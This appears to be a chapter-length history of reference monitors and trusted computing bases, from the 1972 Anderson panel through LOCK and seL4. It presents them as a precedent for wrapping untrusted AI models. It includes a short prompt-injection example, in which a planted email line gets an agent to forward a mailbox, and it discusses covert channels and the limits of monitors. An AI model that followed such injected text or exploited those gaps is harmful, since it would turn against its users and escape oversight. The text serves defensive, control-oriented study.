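# Reference monitors and trusted computing bases as a precedent for wrapping untrusted AI models

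## What are a reference monitor and a trusted computing base?

In computer security, a reference monitor checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, device, network address or other resource against a record of what that program may do. A trusted computing base (TCB) is everything in a system that has to work correctly for the system's security rules to hold, including the reference monitor. Both ideas come from work for the US military in the 1970s, when it wanted to run untrusted programs on machines that held secrets.

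Language models have brought back a version of that problem. A model connected to the right software can read files, send email and run commands, and nobody can yet tell by inspecting it how it will behave in every case, so engineers put software around it to check what it does. Security engineers argued over what properties such software needs fifty years ago.

### The Air Force's problem in 1972

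Early computers served one user at a time. An operator could run a secret job, clear the machine and then start an unclassified one. Time-sharing, which manufacturers began to sell in the mid-1960s, ended that separation. Several people's programs now shared main memory, and only the operating system kept them apart.

The US Air Force wanted to share machines in this way among people with different security clearances, including some with none. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the difficulty on behalf of a ten-member panel that the Air Force had commissioned. Nobody believed that the operating systems could stop users from reading data they were not cleared to see, so bases bought separate computers for separate jobs, ran classified work at night with the remote terminals unplugged, or cleared every user to the level of the most secret item on the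 machine. The panel estimated that these measures cost about $100 million a year. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, reported two large commands' estimates that less than one per cent of their data was classified, though they still had to protect the whole system because of it.

The panel called the danger the "malicious user", meaning someone with a legitimate account, often with permission to write and run programs, who set out to reach data above his clearance. Locks, guards and encrypted lines do not stop such a person, because he already has access to the system. The panel chose the term partly to avoid arguments about motive. A foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk could run the same program, and the defence would have to be the same, whether or not the user had written the program himself.

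Existing systems were very easy to break into. Tiger teams, groups of testers who played the attacker, had attacked both standard commercial systems and systems with extra security controls, and Anderson reported that no known team had failed. He estimated that one person familiar with a system could find and exploit a flaw within a month, for less than $3,000 in total. Repairs helped little. After one successful attack, the owner and the manufacturer of a large system spent 10 to 15 person-years on more than 250 changes to its operating system, and the next attack succeeded with less than a week's work. Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) reported in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that in every one of a large number of general-purpose systems, users could write programs that accessed information without permission.

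A failed attack would not have reassured the panel much. Anderson pointed out that it would have shown only that this team had found nothing, leaving the system's security unknown.

Breaking in was easy because, on most machines of the time, the processor confined a user's program to its own region of memory but suspended that check whenever the operating system was running. The operating system needed access to all of memory to do its work. User programs call on it constantly, for instance to read from a disk, and during each call it acts on the user's behalf with that full access. An attacker needed only one service routine that mishandled an unusual request.

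### What the panel proposed

The panel wanted every "reference" checked, meaning every attempt by any program to reach data, a device or another program. This included attempts by the operating system's own routines when they ran for a user. Anderson called this concept the reference monitor and called the hardware and software that would carry it out the "reference validation mechanism", but later writers mostly use "reference monitor" for both. The active party that makes the request is the subject, and what it requests access to is the object.

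Anderson attached three requirements to the mechanism:

1. It must be tamper-proof. He thought this one obvious: if a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. It "must always be invoked". If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, then those programs have become part of the security machinery, and the first and third requirements apply to them too.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests, and the people doing the analysis must be able to assure themselves that it is complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the checks work in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

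The third requirement came from the panel's experience with existing operating systems. In the second volume, Anderson put their size at upwards of 100,000 instructions and judged it virtually impossible to validate even the static design, meaning the code as written. Validating the code as it ran was harder still, because there was no practical way to show that every possible path through it gave a correct result. The panel therefore proposed collecting the security functions in one small place and leaving the rest unverified.

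The panel wanted a mechanism that could be verified, so "small" is a slightly misleading word for its requirement. In one passage of the second volume Anderson equated the requirement with a mechanism that people can prove correct, and in another he asked for tests that are exhaustive if necessary. Size matters because it limits what proof and testing can cover. But a short program with tangled logic would still be hard to verify, and by 1985 the Department of Defense interpreted the requirement as simplicity of organisation.

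The requirements also depend on one another, as Anderson showed with the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware had a register that kept each user's program inside its own memory, a kind of reference monitor. But the machine switched this check off when GCOS ran on a user's behalf, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which nobody could analyse. It also did not resist tampering, since several teams had already broken in. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system at the time.

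The panel used the name "security kernel" for the part of the system that would contain the checking mechanism and related security functions, and several groups later built kernels. Definitions of the term varied slightly. The Orange Book, the Department of Defense's evaluation standard (1985), quoted Anderson's description of the reference validation mechanism as his definition of the security kernel. The term now usually means the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor in a real system, which is also how the Orange Book's glossary defines it.

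### A request and an access table

The simplest way to picture the monitor's record of permissions is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Anderson printed one, borrowed from the computer scientists Graham and Denning. Here is a smaller, invented table for an airlift office where Baker and Cole share a machine.

| Program running for | Shipments file | Flight plans file | Printer |
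|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | read, write | read | write |
| Cole | read | none | write |

Suppose Baker runs a program from a colleague that is meant to tidy up the shipments file. Partway through, the program tries to write to the flight plans file. The monitor identifies the subject (a program running for Baker), the object (the flight plans file) and the type of access (a write). The entry in Baker's row under flight plans contains only "read", so the monitor refuses the request.

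The monitor did not have to determine what the program was for, because the lookup would give the same result whether the program had a bug or the colleague wanted to sabotage a flight. Under the panel's scheme, any operating system routine the program called would also run with Baker's permissions, so the program could not get around the refusal by having a routine do the writing. GCOS failed to prevent this kind of workaround.

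A program refers to memory so often that a software lookup each time would be far too slow. The panel therefore favoured machines with hardware "descriptors", which Nibaldi (1979) explained in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*. A descriptor holds the starting address of a block of memory, its length and the kinds of access allowed. On each reference, the hardware finds the descriptor for the block the program named. It aborts the operation if the kind of access is wrong, if the address falls beyond the end of the block, or if the program has no descriptor for that block. Software has to consult the table only once, when it sets up the descriptor.

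That shortcut carries a risk, because a descriptor is in effect the remembered result of a check, and that result can go out of date. If Baker loses his right to read the flight plans while his program has them mapped into memory, the program can keep reading them until something cancels the descriptor. Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of any plan to save time by remembering the result of a check, and said that a system that does this must update the remembered results whenever permissions change.

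Their warning belongs to a principle they named "complete mediation", now the standard name for Anderson's second requirement. Every access to every object must be checked, during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. This depends on a foolproof way to tell where each request came from. Complete mediation is one of their eight design principles. Another is "economy of mechanism", which means keeping the design as small and simple as possible and so matches the panel's third requirement. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive" while some of the other principles became everyday practice.

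Sources differ somewhat on who deserves credit for the reference monitor. Anderson wrote that the concept and its principles derived from earlier work by Lampson, Graham, Denning and others on how to represent permissions inside a computer. Yost (2012), in *Col. Roger R. Schell (USAF, ret.) Interview*, credits the formulation of both the reference monitor and the kernel to Major Roger Schell, who managed the study for the Air Force. *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), an interview by the AI safety research institute MIRI, quotes an account in which the panel defined the concepts. These accounts can all be true, because the access table is older than the panel and the panel's report made the three requirements known.

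### What the monitor leaves out

A monitor enforces a table that somebody else has to fill in. If Baker's row had allowed him to write to the flight plans, the monitor would have worked correctly and still let the sabotage through. Anderson stated this limit explicitly, writing that the mechanism "is not a model of secure computing" but a device for containing programs while they run. A model of security, in his sense, is a formal statement of what the system is supposed to protect, from whom, and under what conditions of use. Engineers have to write that statement first and then build a mechanism faithful to it.

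A policy is the set of rules for which accesses are allowed. Nibaldi recommended keeping policy and mechanism separate where possible, so that the same mechanism could serve an army, a bank or a hospital, and so that the rules could change without anyone having to rewrite the checking code and verify it again. Her example policies restrict either who may view information or who may change it. In both cases, the decision may rest with an outside authority or with whoever holds the information.

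Anderson also listed conditions that the reference monitor depends on. The system must already have identified each user. Guards and locks must protect the machine, the communication lines must be secure, and the hardware must work. Security also depends on who builds the monitor. A dishonest programmer could leave a "trap door" in it, a hidden way past the checks, so the panel relied on clearance to decide whom to trust and wanted fully cleared people to write the security code.

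### The trusted computing base

In practice, a system's security depends on more than the code that does the lookup. Nibaldi, who worked at MITRE, a Department of Defense contractor, used "trusted computing base" for all the access control mechanisms in an operating system. She described it as an implementation of a reference monitor and restated the panel's requirements in a different order, with complete mediation first, then self-protection, then verifiability.

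Her TCB includes the kernel and what she called trusted processes, which are programs outside the kernel that are allowed to break the general rules in particular ways. One of her examples lets a user lower the classification of a passage from a secret document when the passage itself is not secret. A strict policy would forbid this, but an office could hardly work without it. Each trusted process needs its own description of how it is allowed to break the rules and a proof that it goes no further. The proof gets harder as the process is given more duties.

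The Department of Defense's Orange Book defines the TCB more broadly, as the totality of hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a computer system that together enforce a security policy. This definition covers systems that have no kernel. Where designers have added security to an existing operating system, the TCB may be the whole operating system, or even the whole computer. It is therefore useful to know how much a system's TCB contains. Even a good TCB depends on people for correct inputs. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance for a user, the TCB will enforce that clearance.

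Drawing this boundary well reduces how much of the system has to be proved secure. Nibaldi argued that a proof of the TCB is enough, because the TCB contains every mechanism that affects security, so the rest of the system cannot violate the policy whatever it does. The Department of Defense made the same point about the strongest class of products, in which most components could be completely untrusted.

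In this field, a component is "trusted" if its failure could break the security policy, whether or not it deserves confidence. It is "trustworthy" if there is good evidence that it will not fail. Every user of GCOS trusted all of its 200,000 or more instructions, because a flaw in any of them might expose his files, but the tiger teams had shown that this code was far from trustworthy. Work on kernels and small TCBs aims to shrink the trusted part of a system until somebody can show that it is trustworthy. The Orange Book mixes the two senses. It reserves "trusted computer system" for one with enough safeguards to handle sensitive material, which is closer to "trustworthy", but its account of the TCB applies to good and bad systems alike. In the chapters that follow, "trusted" always means that a component's failure could break the security policy.

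### Language models, agents and wrapping

A language model is a program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. By repeating this step, it produces answers, plans or computer code. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of numbers that determine its output, so a reviewer cannot learn from source code what the model will do with a given request. The Anderson panel had given up hope of validating even 100,000 instructions that people had written and could read.

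A model by itself only produces text, which has no effect until other software acts on it. That software is called the harness, an ordinary program that feeds the model its input and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output that names an operation and gives the details, such as "write file" with a location and the new contents. The harness runs the operation and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. A model together with a harness that lets it act over many steps is called an agent.

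A model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so it can mistake material for instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a line telling the reader to forward the entire mailbox to an outside address. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it will issue a tool call to forward the mailbox. Prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as if its user had written it. As with Baker's borrowed program, the user is honest, but the harmful request arrives under his name and with his permissions.

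Wrapping a model means running it inside software that checks its requests before they take effect. The software is meant to ensure that the model's output can reach the outside world only through these checks. In the panel's vocabulary, the agent is the subject, the mailbox and the outside address are objects, and a rule about where mail may go is part of the policy. The checking code does the monitor's job and belongs to the TCB, and the purpose of wrapping is to keep the model out of the TCB.

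## Has anyone built one that met all three requirements?

A few teams have come close. Three products passed the evaluation for the Orange Book's top class, which required a proof that a system's design obeyed its security policy but no proof about its code. In 2009 a research group in Australia proved that the code of a small kernel, seL4, was correct, under stated assumptions about the hardware and the start-up code. The operating systems most people use never became small enough to verify.

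### The first kernels

Schell's plan for carrying out the Anderson panel's proposals centred on Multics, a time-sharing system designed at MIT with security as a basic goal. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes Project Guardian, in which Honeywell, MIT and MITRE were to rebuild Multics around a security kernel. The Air Force, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA and Honeywell were to fund the work. Some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and by 1976 the funding had collapsed. The redesign never got past its early stages.

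ARPA then supported several smaller projects. A team at Ford Aerospace started work in 1978 on KSOS, a kernel meant to carry a Unix-like operating system. The Unix of the day had about 10,000 lines of code and 48 system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system). According to Perrine (2002), in *The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS)*, the designers considered that much too big to verify. Their kernel had 32 calls, and they still had to split its specification into five pieces and check each separately, using a theorem-proving program that needed a lot of human help. KSOS later ran military "guards", machines that control what passes between networks at different classification levels. Work on a version for newer computers ended in September 1988, shortly after its first user logged in, when many other Defense Department security projects also closed. The System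 Development Corporation (SDC) worked from 1976 to 1982 on KVM/370, a kernel version of an IBM system. Honeywell's SCOMP, which began as the communications processor for the Multics redesign, did pass the top evaluation, and a descendant was still on sale in 2014.

### Programs that had to break the rules

Most of these kernels enforced two rules that Bell and LaPadula at MITRE had put into mathematical form in 1973. A program may not read data classified above its own level, and it may not write to a file classified below that level. The second rule is meant to stop a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden purpose, from copying secrets into a file that uncleared users can read.

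Ordinary office tasks don't fit rules that separate classification levels. A backup program has to read files at every level and write them all to the same tape. A print service has to handle secret and unclassified documents in one queue. Designers gave these tasks, along with lowering the classification of documents, to what Nibaldi called trusted processes. Each trusted process added to the code that had to be correct.

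Other exceptions emerged only during construction. Schaefer, who worked on security research at SDC before becoming chief scientist of the Defense Department's evaluation centre in 1982, describes one in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* His example is the scheduler, the routine that decides which program runs next. A scheduler with access to only one classification level uses the machine inefficiently, so designers wanted it to have access to all of them. But then a secret program can influence the scheduler's choices and an unclassified program can detect the effect. This creates a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. KVM/370, KSOS and SCOMP all had such processes, and Schaefer reports that they could not be verified directly against the rules on information flow, even if they met their specifications exactly.

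Schaefer traces two changes of vocabulary to this trouble. People in the field began calling their systems "trusted" instead of "secure", and they replaced "security kernel" with "trusted computing base". He thinks the second change led them to abandon the panel's third requirement, because the new term was vague and set no limit on complexity. That seems a little too strong for the Orange Book itself. The book doesn't explicitly demand a kernel because the idea was controversial, but Schaefer also says that its upper classes were meant to have one in Anderson's full sense.

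The exceptions also weakened the mathematical guarantee, because a proof that information never flows downwards doesn't cover a program with permission to send it downwards. According to Lipner, the systems were unusable without trusted processes, but including them meant the model was no longer sound.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

The Orange Book graded products in seven classes, from D for those that failed, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3, to A1. Systems from B1 upwards had to enforce the classification rules. A1 also required a formal specification of the TCB's design and a proof that the design was consistent with the policy. Early drafts had an eighth class, A2, for systems whose makers had also verified the code, but the final version left it out because nobody could yet do that.

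The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation wanted an A1 system that customers could use for everyday work. Its engineers first considered a small kernel with a program on top that imitated VMS, the company's own operating system. Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the engineers dropped this plan because the imitation would have cost about as much to write as VMS itself, Digital would have had to change it whenever VMS changed, and customers who wanted Unix would have needed another one.

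Digital instead built the kernel as a virtual machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine runs a complete operating system, much as a separate computer would. The monitor only has to present the hardware's interface, which is simpler than an operating system's and rarely changes.

This works if, whenever an operating system attempts a privileged operation, the processor stops it and hands control to the monitor, which performs the operation or refuses. On Digital's VAX computers, several instructions could reveal or change privileged information without triggering this handover. Digital closed these gaps by changing the microcode, the built-in program that carries out the processor's instructions.

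The VAX's four privilege levels posed another problem, because VMS used all four and the monitor needed the highest one for itself. The engineers ran the top two levels of each virtual machine at the real machine's second level. This removed the barrier between those two levels inside VMS, but VMS had used it only to contain bugs, because any code at its second level could already move to the first at any time.

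In the panel's terms, the main subjects were whole virtual machines and the main objects were whole disks, real or simulated. A user who broke into the operating system of his own virtual machine could, at worst, affect other machines that shared a disk with it. The kernel could be fairly simple because it didn't deal with individual files, but it also couldn't distinguish between people using the same virtual machine. KVM/370 had this limitation too, and Schaefer thinks it would have received a D, despite its strong design, because the Orange Book required systems to hold individuals accountable.

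The kernel was good enough for daily use. About 40 engineers and managers used it on a typical day, developing the kernel in virtual machines that ran on the kernel itself. It had roughly 50,000 lines of code. In 1990 the team was proving properties of the kernel's formal specification, as A1 required, but not of its code.

Digital also worked on covert timing channels. Virtual machines on one computer share the wiring that carries data to and from memory. A program in one machine can signal a program in another by using this wiring heavily or leaving it idle, and the second program can detect the difference by timing its own work. Wei-Ming Hu described the countermeasure in *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time* (1991). The kernel added random variation to every clock a virtual machine could consult, so that such signals carried less information per second.

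The evaluation ended in 1990, before it was complete, because Digital thought the market was too small. This can't have been a great surprise, since Karger and colleagues had rejected the VMS imitation partly because its running costs were too high for the "limited market" in A1 systems, and they had expected export controls on the result.

### What high assurance cost on LOCK

The best cost figures come from LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, a government research project that set out to meet or exceed A1. Honeywell began the work in 1987 and two years later spun the team off as Secure Computing Corporation. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) calculates the cost of each part of the project from the detailed records that government contractors must keep of their hours. Development up to 1992 cost about $23 million.

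LOCK made its access decisions on a separate processor with its own copy of the access records, which made them harder for an attacker on the main machine to corrupt. A version of Unix ran outside the TCB, and even its most powerful account, the "superuser", had to obey LOCK's rules. Fewer than 1,000 lines of C ran in the processor's most privileged mode. The machine ran at about 97 per cent of the speed of the same vendor's ordinary Unix computer.

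LOCK's TCB as a whole had 115,887 lines of code: 42,202 in the kernel on the main processor, 45,078 on the separate processor, and 28,607 in trusted programs outside the kernel. Since a line of C usually becomes several machine instructions, the trusted code alone was larger than the 100,000 instructions that Anderson had despaired of validating.

| Part of the work | Hours without high assurance | Extra hours for high assurance | Increase |
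|---|---|---|---|
| TCB software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| All software development | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

Smith thinks 58 per cent may overstate the relative cost of formal assurance for the TCB, because the baseline leaves out shared work such as system testing. The figure also understates the full cost of an A1 rating, because LOCK never went through the evaluation. Secure Computing was a struggling young company and could not risk the expense. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, quote a much lower estimate from 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) said that a properly designed system would probably cost no more than 10 per cent extra.

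For this money the LOCK team proved that the design of the TCB's interface obeyed the policy. They also tried to write specifications close to the level of the code, but these became too complex for the software tools of the late 1980s. They systematically matched the design to the code only for the data structures and two of the TCB's services. The design proofs were machine-checked, but people questioned whether the proof checker was sound, and the proofs were too long for mathematicians to check by hand.

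Writing the formal specifications, proving them and matching them to code uncovered 68 per cent of the known flaws in LOCK's classification mechanism. The proofs alone found a quarter of the flaws with 8 per cent of the assurance effort, although the specifications had to be written first. But most of what can go wrong with a computer lies outside that mechanism. A 90-day study of the Standard Mail Guard, the product that grew out of LOCK, found about 205 flaws, and only 12 per cent concerned the classification rules. Smith reports that the formally assured LOCK was too unreliable for serious use. Its successor became dependable through a far larger testing programme, and military and government sites then installed it.

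The mail guard also showed that one exception can make a proof much less useful. The guard passed email between secret and unclassified networks after the sender had confirmed that a message contained nothing secret. The classification rules forbid sending messages from the secret side to the unclassified side, so the guard's application software bypassed them. The proof then showed that the system enforced the rules except when privileged software bypassed them, which Smith says made the formal analysis irrelevant to the guard's real work. In later releases, the team expanded the policy to describe what the guard was supposed to do, and the proofs became relevant again.

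### Why the Orange Book ended

The Orange Book expected vendors to start at C2 and work their way up. Insiders called B1 "training wheels" for the stricter classes. But Lipner counts 12 completed evaluations at C2 by 1990 and only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, at B2 or above.

Few customers wanted the stricter systems. Businesses had no use for classification labels. Within government, the Naval Research Laboratory found that a system based on Bell and LaPadula's rules was almost unusable for email between people at different security levels. When the Air Force asked for a B2 system, a procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it. Schaefer adds that he and his colleagues could not persuade the evaluation centre's director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products the centre had approved.

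The evaluations were slow and hard to predict. The Orange Book's language had seemed clear to people who had worked together for years, but evaluators and vendors read it differently. IBM's RACF, which an early draft had named as a likely C2 product, was rated C1. Two insiders, Lipner and Schaefer, remember different reasons. Lipner recalls that a new file might still contain data from deleted ones, and Schaefer recalls that customers could turn off the audit log. Evaluators treated their rulings on unclear passages as precedents. A ruling could take weeks to years, and it usually added a requirement. By the end of a long evaluation, the vendor was often selling a later version of the product, and some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete.

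The Orange Book assumed that many people at simple terminals would share one machine, but by 1991 offices were buying personal computers and networks. Organisations with classified data mostly gave each classification level its own network and moved data between them on disks.

Schaefer mainly blames the evaluation process for killing off trusted products. Lipner puts more weight on demand, and MacKenzie and Pottinger also argue that the market undercut high-assurance systems. The record of the lower evaluation classes suggests that demand mattered more. Vendors kept submitting C2 and B1 products even though many of the quarrels Lipner describes were about them. From 1987 a government policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required C2 systems for national security information, and C2 evaluations then increased. No comparable policy created a market for A1.

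A C2 system has to identify its users, control their access to files and keep an audit log, but it doesn't need a small TCB or a formal proof. Mainstream operating systems settled on roughly this arrangement. When a program opens a file, the operating system checks whether its user has permission. The checking code is part of a kernel that, as Schaefer complains, has millions of lines, all running with full privileges. A flaw in almost any of them might let an attacker get around the check. Perrine heard a Microsoft speaker in 2002 scoff at the idea of fixing that much code. These systems kept a form of mediation but gave up on verifiability, so nobody could show that the mediation was complete.

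An international scheme called the Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s. In 2014 the American body that ran the newer scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't provide enough security to justify their cost.

### seL4

By then, a group at the Australian research institute NICTA had completed a proof about the C code of a working kernel, a kind of proof the Orange Book had dropped as out of reach. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes the work.

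seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that it does only what has to run with full privilege, such as dividing up memory, scheduling programs and passing messages. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. It controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that a program can use but cannot forge. Each one names an object and what its holder may do with it. A program's capabilities are therefore like one row of the access table, and the kernel checks for the right one when the program asks it to operate on an object.

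The group first wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel call should do. They then proved, using a more detailed intermediate version, that the specification allows everything the C code can do. A program called a proof assistant checked every step. If the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, overrun a buffer or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever requests a hostile program makes. People had already used the code before it was verified. Testing had found 16 defects, and the verification of the C code found another 144.

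The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language, less than a tenth of LOCK's TCB. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including 9 for reusable tools and methods. Even without those 9, the proof took five times as much work as the kernel. Formal assurance added 58 per cent to the software labour on LOCK's TCB, but LOCK's proofs covered only the design. People wrote the seL4 proofs by hand, long before AI systems could do much of this work.

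A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification allows the wrong things, so later proofs dealt with security directly. In 2011 the group proved integrity, meaning that a program cannot change data unless its capabilities authorize it. In 2013 they proved that a suitably configured system also stops information from flowing where the policy forbids it. Another result that year showed that the compiled kernel for one type of Arm processor matches the C code, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

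These proofs assume that the hardware behaves as the group's model describes. The original proof also assumed that the assembly code, the cache handling and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Devices that can write to memory directly must be switched off, trusted or restricted by other hardware. The information-flow proof does not cover timing, so the kind of channel Digital tried to slow down with its fuzzy clocks could still exist. The proofs also apply only to particular configurations. As of early 2025 there were verified versions for Arm, Intel-type and RISC-V processors, with different amounts proved for each, but none that used several processor cores at once. A foundation set up in 2020 looks after the kernel and its proofs.

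Within these limits, seL4 has the best claim to meet all three requirements. It mediates access to the objects it manages, programs outside it cannot alter it, and it has been verified. But a microkernel provides very little. Somebody still has to decide which capabilities each program receives. If several users share a file system that runs on top of seL4, the file system has to keep their files apart, and the kernel's proof does not cover whether it does. The file system is then again a trusted process, although the kernel can limit what else it can access.

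### Did the programme fail?

Lipner, who reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, thinks it did more harm than good overall. If the aim was a rich supply of high-assurance systems, he finds it hard to call the result anything but a failure. Researchers spent years on formal models, and vendors spent years on documents and features that customers never used. When people began to publish flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products turned out to be no safer than others. This finding is weaker evidence against the Anderson panel's ideas than it sounds, because nearly all the evaluated products in use came from the lower classes, which didn't require a small or formally verified TCB.

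Results were better when a customer had a specific need and paid to have it met. KSOS ran guards for the Navy and Air Force, and LOCK's successor carried mail between classified and unclassified networks around the world. In a later programme for the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers were given full control of one virtual machine on board and failed to break out of it. These systems had narrow jobs, and their owners had good reason to fear a breach. In 1972 the Air Force had wanted a general-purpose computer that cleared and uncleared users could share, but that kind of machine never found a wide market.

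## What can a monitor enforce, even in principle?

Even a monitor that met all three requirements could not enforce some policies. A monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce rules against particular events, such as a write to the flight plans file, but it cannot make the program do anything useful or determine exactly whether the program is leaking a secret. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what such a monitor can enforce, and later work has shown how much more a monitor with additional powers can enforce.

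### Rules a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider calls one run of a program an execution. It is a sequence of steps, each as small as one memory access or as large as sending an email, and it may be endless because some programs never finish. For many purposes, a policy is a set of allowed executions. Baker's row in the access table, for instance, allows every execution in which his programs never write to the flight plans file. Schneider's full definition is broader because whether a program satisfies some policies, including some secrecy policies, depends on all of its possible executions together.

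His monitors see each step just before it happens, and either let it go ahead or halt the program. Reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls all work like this. Such a monitor can remember everything the program has done so far in this execution. It doesn't know what the program will do next, or what it would have done with different input. This limits the policies it can enforce in three ways:

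1. The policy has to judge each execution by itself, because the monitor sees only one.
2. If the policy rejects an execution that has reached a certain step, it must also reject every continuation. The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might stop there.
3. Every violation has to show after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor should act.

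Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, a term that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for rules that some "bad thing" never happens. In symbols, let $\Gamma$ be the set of allowed executions, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of an execution $\sigma$. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin \Gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin \Gamma$$

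In words, if an execution breaks the rule, it has done so by some definite step, and no later steps $\tau$ can undo the violation. Access control fits this description because the forbidden access is itself the violation, and a program that has read a file cannot reverse the read.

A monitor that can only watch and halt a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Suppose that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for the printer. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but halting the program doesn't prevent the violation, since time keeps passing. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) proved in *Edit Automata* that, for programs that eventually finish, a monitor that can halt the program before any step can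 enforce every safety property that a computer can check.

### A monitor with two states

Schneider illustrates his result with a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A narrower version forbids network messages after the program has read a secret file. To enforce the narrower rule, a monitor has to remember only whether the program has read a secret file.

Schneider describes such monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and, for each state, a list of the allowed steps and the state each one leads to. If the program attempts a step that isn't on the list for the current state, the monitor halts it before the step takes effect. The automaton for this rule needs two states, labeled "clean" and "exposed" in the table below. The program starts in the clean state, where it may do anything, but reading a secret file moves it to the exposed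 state. There it may do anything except send a network message, and it can never return to the clean state.

| Step the program attempts | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public price list | clean | allow | clean |
| Send a network message | clean | allow | clean |
| Read a secret file | clean | allow | exposed |
| Write to a local file | exposed | allow | exposed |
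| Send a network message | exposed | halt | |

Even if the two messages are identical, the monitor treats them differently because of what happened between them, which a fixed access table could not do.

The rule works only if the engineers have identified every operation that sends a network message. Schneider warns that some of these operations may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This requirement is complete mediation again, and the theorem assumes it is met. The monitor must also keep its record of the current state where the program cannot change it, which is part of being tamper-proof.

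The trace also shows a gap in the policy itself. If a second program can read the local file and send messages, the secret can leave in two stages without either program breaking the rule. Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing to a less classified file is meant to close this kind of gap.

Security automata are easy to combine. Running several together enforces all of their rules, so engineers can build a long policy from short, readable ones. A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one. For example, a monitor that halts every program at its first step breaks no safety rule, but it also stops the programs from doing anything useful.

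### Promises that something will happen

Suppose a shop must serve every customer who has paid. Schneider gives an automaton that comes close to enforcing this rule. Once a customer has paid, the shop's program is allowed only one step, which is to serve that customer. This prevents the program from doing other business first, but it can still do nothing. Waiting never definitely violates the rule, because the program might serve the customer at the next step.

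Rules of this kind are liveness properties: however badly an execution has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy the rule. A monitor can't enforce such a rule by halting the program, because a halted program can't serve anyone.

Adding a deadline turns a promise to serve the customer into a safety property. "Serve the customer within 100 steps" is violated at a definite moment, so a monitor can enforce it by halting the program at step 99. The program has then obeyed the rule as written, but the customer has still received nothing. A monitor of this kind can stop an untrusted program from doing forbidden things, but it can't make the program do its job well, or at all.

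### Why secrecy depends on other executions

The usual formal definition of secrecy is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer published in 1982. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with a second if nothing the first does can influence what the second sees afterwards. If programs that handle secrets are noninterfering with public ones, someone who watches only the public output learns nothing about the secrets.

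Whether a program leaks a secret depends on executions that didn't happen. Suppose two programs can each read one secret bit and print one public bit. Coin ignores the secret and prints the result of a coin toss, while Copy prints the secret.

| Secret bit | Printed bit | Possible for Coin? | Possible for Copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

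Suppose the program Copy prints a secret bit and the program Coin prints a random one. An outsider who sees Copy's output learns the secret, which Coin's output doesn't reveal. But every execution of Copy is also a possible execution of Coin, so a monitor that relies only on the sequence of secret and printed bits, and never halts Coin, can never halt Copy either. Copy leaks because it cannot produce the two executions in which the printed bit differs from the secret, and no monitor can observe executions that never happen.

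Schneider makes the same argument in general terms. Removing executions from a program never makes the program violate a safety property but can make it violate a secrecy policy, so secrecy is not a safety property. Developers run into a related problem because they often start with a loose design and make it more specific in stages. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* notes that this procedure is well established for safety properties but tends not to preserve security properties. For example, replacing Coin's random choice with a definite one could turn it into Copy.

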